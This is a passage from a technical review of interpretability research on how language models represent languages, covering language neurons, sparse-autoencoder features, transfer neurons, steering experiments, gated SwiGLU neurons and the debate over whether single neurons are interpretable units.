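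Similar tests in the distribution-aware study gave clearer results. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a language's neurons lowered accuracy on a reading test in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points and hardly changed accuracy in the others.

### Dictionary features that follow the context

Like neurons, dictionary features may track the language of the passage or only the current token. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, using public dictionaries for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they ranked features by the difference between their average activation in that language and their average in nine others.

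They then mixed languages within a sentence by having GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun and replacing the noun with its translation. The Spanish features were weakly active on a French or Korean noun by itself, and considerably more active when the same noun ended a Spanish sentence. The feature for the noun's own language became less active after the Spanish words. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

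This is good evidence that the features depend on context, because the noun was the same in both conditions. Smith's German feature in Pythia still needs this kind of test. But the Spanish features were most active on Spanish nouns, so they combine evidence from the passage with evidence from the current token. The sample was also small, with five sentences per language.

To measure whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream $x$ that lies along a feature's direction $d$, scaled to length 1:

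$$x'=x-(d\cdot x)\,d.$$

This raised the loss much more in the intended language than in the others. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed French more than the sum of their separate effects. The method also removes whatever other features add along the same direction, so it is less precise than subtracting only the feature's own contribution, which Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic. Some features also served more than one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was among the top two for Spanish.

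Harrasse and colleagues found features in their small multilingual models that behave much like context neurons. A few features in the last layers are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. They are inactive mostly at the beginning of a text, where the language is still ambiguous, as we would expect if the model has to collect evidence first.

### Shared concepts and transfer neurons

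Evidence suggests that models share much of what they learn across languages rather than learning the same facts separately for each one. In an Anthropic study that Willison (2025) describes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The researchers used the *Circuit Tracing* method, which Harrasse and colleagues later applied to their small multilingual models.

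The shared circuits still have to produce a word in the right language. According to Harrasse and colleagues, the Claude study found early features that indicate the output language in particular contexts. They also found such features in their own models, for example after the last quotation mark in *The opposite of "men" is "*, but not consistently in other prompts. In their models, language-specific features were most common in the early and late layers, while features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages. This was also true of a model they trained without any English.

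*The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese more narrowly. Multilingual models used the same circuit in both languages for a grammatical process that both have. They used additional attention heads and MLPs for a process that only some languages have, such as marking a verb's tense by changing its form. Even separately trained English-only and Chinese-only models developed the same circuit for the shared process.

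Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that move text into and out of the shared representation. They averaged a layer's internal states over many sentences to get a central point $C$ for each language, and another for the shared space from English sentences and their translations. A neuron's score is the average over sentences of

$$\cos(h+a_i v_i,\;C)-\cos(h,\;C),$$

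where $h$ is the state before the MLP, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its output vector. A positive score means that the neuron moves the state towards $C$. The researchers selected the 1,000 neurons that moved text most strongly into the shared space in layers 1 to 20 of Llama 3 8B, and the 1,000 that moved it most strongly towards a particular language in layers 21 to 32.

The neurons that move text out of the shared space were more language-specific than those that move it in. This makes sense because text from every language moves into the same space, but has to move out to a different place for each language. Of the neurons that were inbound for Dutch or Italian, 75% were inbound for both.

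Among questions that the model had originally answered well, switching off the inbound neurons lowered the average score for answer quality from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch and to 0.15 in Italian. Switching off random neurons lowered it by at most 0.04. But the score fell by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. If these neurons matter because they bring text closer to English, we might expect larger drops in Japanese and Korean, since Dutch and Italian are already close to English in the early layers. The neurons may therefore have other uses, such as retrieving facts. Repeating the test with English questions, which need no transfer, would help separate these explanations.

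### Detecting a language and choosing one

In ordinary text, the next token is usually in the same language as the previous ones, so a single neuron can both detect the language and help choose the language of the next token, as L3N669 does. In translation, the model reads one language and writes another, so detecting the input language and choosing the output language are separate tasks.

The location of language neurons in larger models suggests such a division, but the evidence conflicts. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language neurons in the second of LLaMA-2 70B's 80 layers, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found them mainly in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks in the early layers. The German neuron in Pythia is near the middle, in the fourth of six layers.

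The newer generation of models does not fully explain the difference, because Tezuka and Inoue found language-specific neurons near both ends of the closely related Llama 3 8B. The choice of languages, text and cutoffs may matter too. Low entropy can also have different causes at different depths. An early neuron that responds to most Chinese characters can pass LAPE's test without using any context, while a late one may be active because the model is about to produce Chinese. The mixed sentences that Deng and colleagues used could distinguish these cases.

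There is better evidence that late neurons affect the choice of language. When Gurgurov and colleagues applied Llama's final readout to earlier layers, tokens in the target language appeared mainly from layer 25 onwards. They also tried to change the language of the model's answers to six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the average activation $b_i$ of each neuron for the desired language:

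$$a_i\leftarrow a_i+b_i.$$

With the largest sets of neurons, 55% of the answers were in the desired language. Replacing the activations with $b_i$ succeeded 43% of the time, perhaps because it erased information about the rest of the sentence. Languages that are probably common in the training text, such as German and Japanese, were easier to produce.

Steering works better when the prompt is already in the desired language. LLaMA-2 70B often answered questions in the wrong language, and only 40% of its answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text, the share rose to 99%.

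The distribution-aware study shows that switching to English and switching away from it depend on different neurons. Some of its English neurons had a positive average activation in English, and others had a negative one. Steering with the positive neurons changed the output to English 96% of the time, but changed it from English to another chosen language only 15% of the time. With the negative neurons, these rates were 71% and 75%.

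*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* interprets the negative neurons as a separate circuit for leaving English. More simply, some of them may detect non-English text. If a neuron is positive in six languages and negative only in English, the method assigns it to English, because that is the smaller group. Raising the neuron to its usual value in the other languages would then signal to later layers that the text is not English. This would not be a new kind of neuron, since some universal neurons in GPT-2 are always active on non-English text.

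Detecting the input language and choosing the output language are probably separate jobs that share information. In the models Harrasse and colleagues studied, late language features draw on early ones. Replacing one language's late features with another's made the translated word rank much higher, but making it the top prediction usually required further changes. A 12-layer model had clear language-specific layers at both ends, while a four-layer model did not. Pythia 70M, with six layers, may be too shallow to separate the two jobs. However, the four-layer model was also trained on simpler text, which may help explain the difference.

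One could test the separation by recording language neurons while a model translates from French to German. At the last token before the translation, a neuron that detects the passage's language should still indicate French, while one that controls the output language should already indicate German.

### What resembles the circuit in Pythia

Larger models have neurons and features that are active throughout a language, and Deng and colleagues show that at least some features depend on the surrounding words. Ablating these neurons or features often damages the intended language most. These findings extend what researchers found in Pythia, although single neurons have much smaller effects in larger models.

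None of these studies tests whether particular completions depend on a language neuron, as particular German completions depend on L3N669. In their ablation and steering experiments, the change can reach the output by every route, so the experiments cannot distinguish a direct boost to a language's tokens from an effect on later n-gram units. *The Same but Different* comes closer because it identifies additional components that the model uses for a process only some languages have, but it does not show that a language neuron controls them.

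Deng and colleagues used language features to gate an intervention. They added a steering vector, which pushes the output towards another language, only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. Compared with unconditional steering in one layer, gated steering in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate for Spanish from 86% to 97% but lowered it for Thai from 88% to 78%. These results show that the features can be a useful signal for when to intervene, but not that Llama's own later layers use them as gates.

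The design of Llama's neurons raises another possibility. Each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream $x$:

$$z_i=\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ can respond to different properties. If the first factor is positive only in German and the second is large only after the beginning of a certain German word, the neuron has a strong output only when both conditions hold. A Pythia neuron needs a threshold to combine the two kinds of evidence, but a Llama neuron can multiply them.

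LAPE measures only the first factor, which for such a neuron is positive throughout German text. It would therefore classify the neuron as a German neuron even if the neuron's output is close to zero on almost every token. Some of the language neurons in these studies could be neurons that complete contextual n-grams. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the first factor is positive with how often the product is large.

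They could also repeat the trigram experiment from Pythia on Llama, ablating the language neurons in its middle layers. If the completions failed while the direct boost to German tokens remained, Llama's later layers would depend on those neurons the way Pythia's depend on L3N669.

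## Whether context is held by single neurons or by groups of them

Pinning a single neuron raised Pythia 70M's loss on German by more than 10%, and removing one French neuron had a similar effect. But the Arabic feature in the one-layer model is spread over 27 neurons, and no single neuron matches it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, while several studies from 2026 conclude that it often is.

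The German and Arabic results come from different methods. Quirke and colleagues looked for the neuron with the largest effect on German and did not measure the combined effect of the others. Bricken and colleagues started with a pattern of activity for Arabic and looked for a neuron that matched it. The same language could have both an influential neuron and a wider pattern that includes it. Researchers could test this for German by training a sparse autoencoder on the MLP that contains L3N669. If the German feature's direction had a coefficient near 1 for that neuron, both methods would identify the same single neuron. If L3N669 were one of many neurons with moderate coefficients, it would be the most influential member of a group.

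### Width, depth and rarity

Width probably explains part of the difference, because the one-layer model has far fewer neurons to spare for one language than Pythia 70M does.

Rarity is a weaker explanation, because both models learned from the Pile, where German may be no more common than Arabic script. But a German detector may be more useful than an Arabic one, because the model can predict much of what follows an Arabic token from that token alone, while "die" could be German or English.

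Deeper models do not need a single neuron to detect a language either. The logits and the neurons in later layers all depend on weighted sums, so a pattern across 27 neurons can work as well as one neuron. But a language detector has more uses in a deeper model. For example, it can control German n-grams as well as raise the logits of German tokens. These added uses make the detector more important, and in toy networks the important features were the ones that received their own dimensions.

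Languages can also share neurons cheaply because they rarely occur together. Three on-off neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ can distinguish eight languages if each language has its own pattern. Suppose German turns on $a$ and $b$ but not $c$. A later unit can then compute

$$a+b-c-2,$$

which is 0 in German and −1 or lower in every other language. A dedicated German neuron $d$ would supply $d-1$, which is also 0 in German and −1 elsewhere. The shared code can therefore gate German n-grams just as well, with three neurons in place of eight.

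The disadvantage appears when the evidence is mixed. Suppose Dutch turns on $b$ and $c$ but not $a$, and a passage halfway between German and Dutch gives activations of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The matching expressions for German and Dutch are then both −1, as are those for the language that turns on all three neurons and the one that turns on only $b$, so two absent languages look as likely as the two present ones. Dedicated neurons would give 0.5 for German, 0.5 for Dutch and 0 for the rest. Since evidence for a language builds up gradually, such intermediate values should be common near the start of a passage.

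### The effect of the activation function

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately favours features that align with single neurons, and the strength of this effect depends on the function. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. For two unrelated tasks, 74% of the softplus neurons were specialised for one task, compared with 30% of the tanh neurons.

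The researchers then tried to remove one task without harming the other. They removed either a set of neurons or a subspace (a set of directions that can each involve many neurons). Their score is high when each removal damages only the task it targets.

| What they removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

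The tanh networks kept the tasks partly separate, but in directions that did not line up with neurons. So the activation function can determine whether looking at single neurons works. The choice of activation function probably does not explain the difference between German and Arabic, because GELU in Pythia and ReLU in the one-layer model both resemble softplus.

Saha and colleagues also separated grammar and meaning into different subspaces in language models, although the same units contributed to both. They tested this by checking which sentences were neighbours in each subspace, and did not ablate anything. They averaged a whole layer's representation over tokens. In a transformer, that representation usually comes from the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates, so we would not expect those coordinates to specialise.

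Unlike ReLU, GELU lets a neuron's output vary a little when its input is negative. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studies a group of neurons that use this negative range to separate similar inputs, especially function words such as determiners and prepositions. Ablating only the negative range damaged the models' handling of syntax, and the damage grew over training. So a neuron that looks inactive can still carry information, possibly including how a language uses a word like "die".

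### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers estimated each unit's influence on the choice, kept the most influential units and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's behaviour remained:

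$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, measured for the full model $M$, for the circuit $C$ alone, and with every unit ablated ($\varnothing$). If these differences are 4, 3.6 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, similar to the number of dictionary features needed. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from that output needed about 100 times as many units. The result weakens the case that researchers need a dictionary to find small circuits, but these circuits still use a group of neurons rather than a single one.

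The most direct evidence about languages is in an appendix to the study, where the researchers asked Llama for the opposites of six adjectives in nine languages, 54 prompts in total. They found hundreds of neurons whose contribution to the answer strongly separated one language from the rest. These neurons were in all parts of the model, with a large concentration in the final layers, and no single neuron controlled the output language.

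Model size alone cannot explain this. In the same model, changing one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

Some of the hundreds of language neurons are probably not context neurons. One first-layer neuron separates the English prompts perfectly, but its automatic description covers only tokens that correspond to "Answer", a word in the English version of the prompt. All six prompts in a language share most of their wording, so a neuron that detects one word can look like a neuron that detects the language. A wider variety of sentences would help distinguish the two.

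The largest contributor among the neurons supplied an average of 24% of the attribution score for Hindi and none for the other languages. It is in the last layer, so it has no later neurons to influence. It could boost Hindi tokens directly, as L3N669 does with German tokens, but it could not control trigrams as L3N669 does.

### How context controls a gated neuron

Llama's gated neurons use a design called SwiGLU, as do most other current models. Each neuron multiplies a gate, $\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)$, by a second factor, $u\cdot x$. When $g\cdot x$ is large and positive, the gate is open and the product has the same sign as $u\cdot x$. The neuron adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream in proportion to this product, so it can add $w$ in one context and subtract it in another.

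This solves the earlier problem of "gut" and "bot" in German and "got" and "but" in English more simply. In this invented example, the gate opens after the letter "g", and the second input is positive in German and negative in English.

| Last letter | Language | Gate input | After SiLU | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | German | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| g | English | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
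| b | German | −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.3 |
| b | English | −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.3 |

If $w$ raises the logit of "ut" and lowers that of "ot", the neuron promotes "gut" in German and "got" in English. A second neuron, whose gate opens after "b" and whose output is the opposite, promotes "bot" in German and "but" in English.

The context here acts through the second input, so LAPE, which measures only the gate, would miss this neuron if "g" were equally common in both languages. The method that Arora and colleagues used to estimate influence has a different limitation. In this example, it would always credit the letter and the language equally, because it gives each factor half of the credit to avoid counting their product twice.

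The two inputs can also detect related evidence, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls double checking. For example, a German neuron might activate only when the passage already contains German words and the current token fits German.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responds to a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic. Its automatic description, based on when it activates, does not mention the name. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works by subtracting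 its output vector.

Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the method nudges the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer moves. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix $J$. A neuron's effect on token $t$ is then approximately

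$$u_t\cdot Jw,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit. The logit weight $u_t\cdot w$ covers only the direct route, while $J$ includes the average effect through later layers.

The average could still hide much of what L3N669 does. The neuron helps complete a German trigram only after the first two tokens have appeared, which is the case at almost no positions in a general sample of text. The J-lens would therefore probably show the neuron's boost to German tokens but few of the trigrams. Researchers could average over German trigrams alone to see whether the neuron's apparent role changes.

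The 1% also depends on what counts as unrelated. Neuron 489 in the one-layer model responds to several non-English languages and promotes tokens in Russian and Korean. It is monosemantic if "non-English text" counts as one concept, but not if each language counts as a separate concept.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers call a neuron a context-gated steering vector, where "context" means anything that activates it. They selected neurons to detect harmful text, which is a category of text, like German. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have used information that the selected neurons lacked.

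### Coarse neurons and mixed ones

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a famous example from the original model, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

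Smaller versions of the improved model had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind. Neuron 489 fits this pattern if it is a coarse detector of non-English text that would split into a neuron for each language in a wider model. But another neuron in the same study responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, which share no obvious category.

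Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses that are related to its old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Researchers could use Pythia's checkpoints to test this explanation on the neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and German words beginning with "Schönhe". If the explanation is right, intermediate steps should connect these responses during training.

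In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These shares depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and whether it counts similar idioms in two languages as one thing. A neuron for an idiom in both German and Dutch could have a single job and still be useless for telling the languages apart.

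In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream, where the need is greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. In Pythia 70M, the outputs of 12,288 neurons share a stream of 512 numbers, so German could have its own neuron even though its direction in the stream overlaps with many others.

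Single neurons can also detect n-grams. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found many neurons in the early layers that detect tokens or n-grams. In Pythia, by contrast, groups of neurons jointly detect "social security". Some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model also had many neurons that never activated on a large, diverse collection of text, which is hard to explain if every layer is short of neurons.

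### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations at each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they belong to. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others.

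A language model then used written descriptions of the neurons to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. As with the probes, such accuracy can still mean many false alarms if the neuron rarely activates in ordinary text. Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations. A German neuron fits within this range if German is rare, but a neuron for code in general might not, because code from GitHub makes up 7.59% of the Pile. If a neuron were active on all of that code, at most 40% of those activations could be in the top 3%.

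In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
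| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining one prediction may therefore involve more neurons in larger models, even if each neuron has a clear role. This would fit the small effect of removing a single context neuron from a larger Pythia model, but the counts do not measure how many of the neurons detect a language or domain.

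*Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. As models grow, the number of these neurons rises, but they make up a smaller share of all neurons and become more selective. The remaining neurons do not show the same specialisation.

Results from mixture-of-experts models are harder to interpret because a router chooses which tokens each expert processes. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective on the tokens routed to them. In two models, however, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens. If a router sent most German text to one expert, that expert's neurons could look like German neurons even though the router had done the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that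 Tigges and colleagues used, whose routing depends much less on token identity.

### The choice of text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the text in the sample, and proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Rare languages are another good test. If German makes up 0.1% of the sample, doubling the loss on German raises the average loss by only about 0.1%. A model could lose most of its ability in many rare languages and still stay within the 2.9% limit.

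The choice of text also affects dictionaries. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a basic unit should describe a model's activations accurately and keep a clear meaning across different texts. It reports that neither neurons nor commonly used dictionary features fully meet both requirements.

The main results in this dispute concern neurons in general, apart from the test of nine languages by Arora and colleagues, so the question is largely untested for context neurons. One could repeat the pruning experiment separately on German, Arabic and Go code, and record which neurons stay active throughout each text. Pruning all other neurons would then show whether a few context neurons are enough to keep the model predicting in the right language, or whether it also needs the weaker activity of many more.
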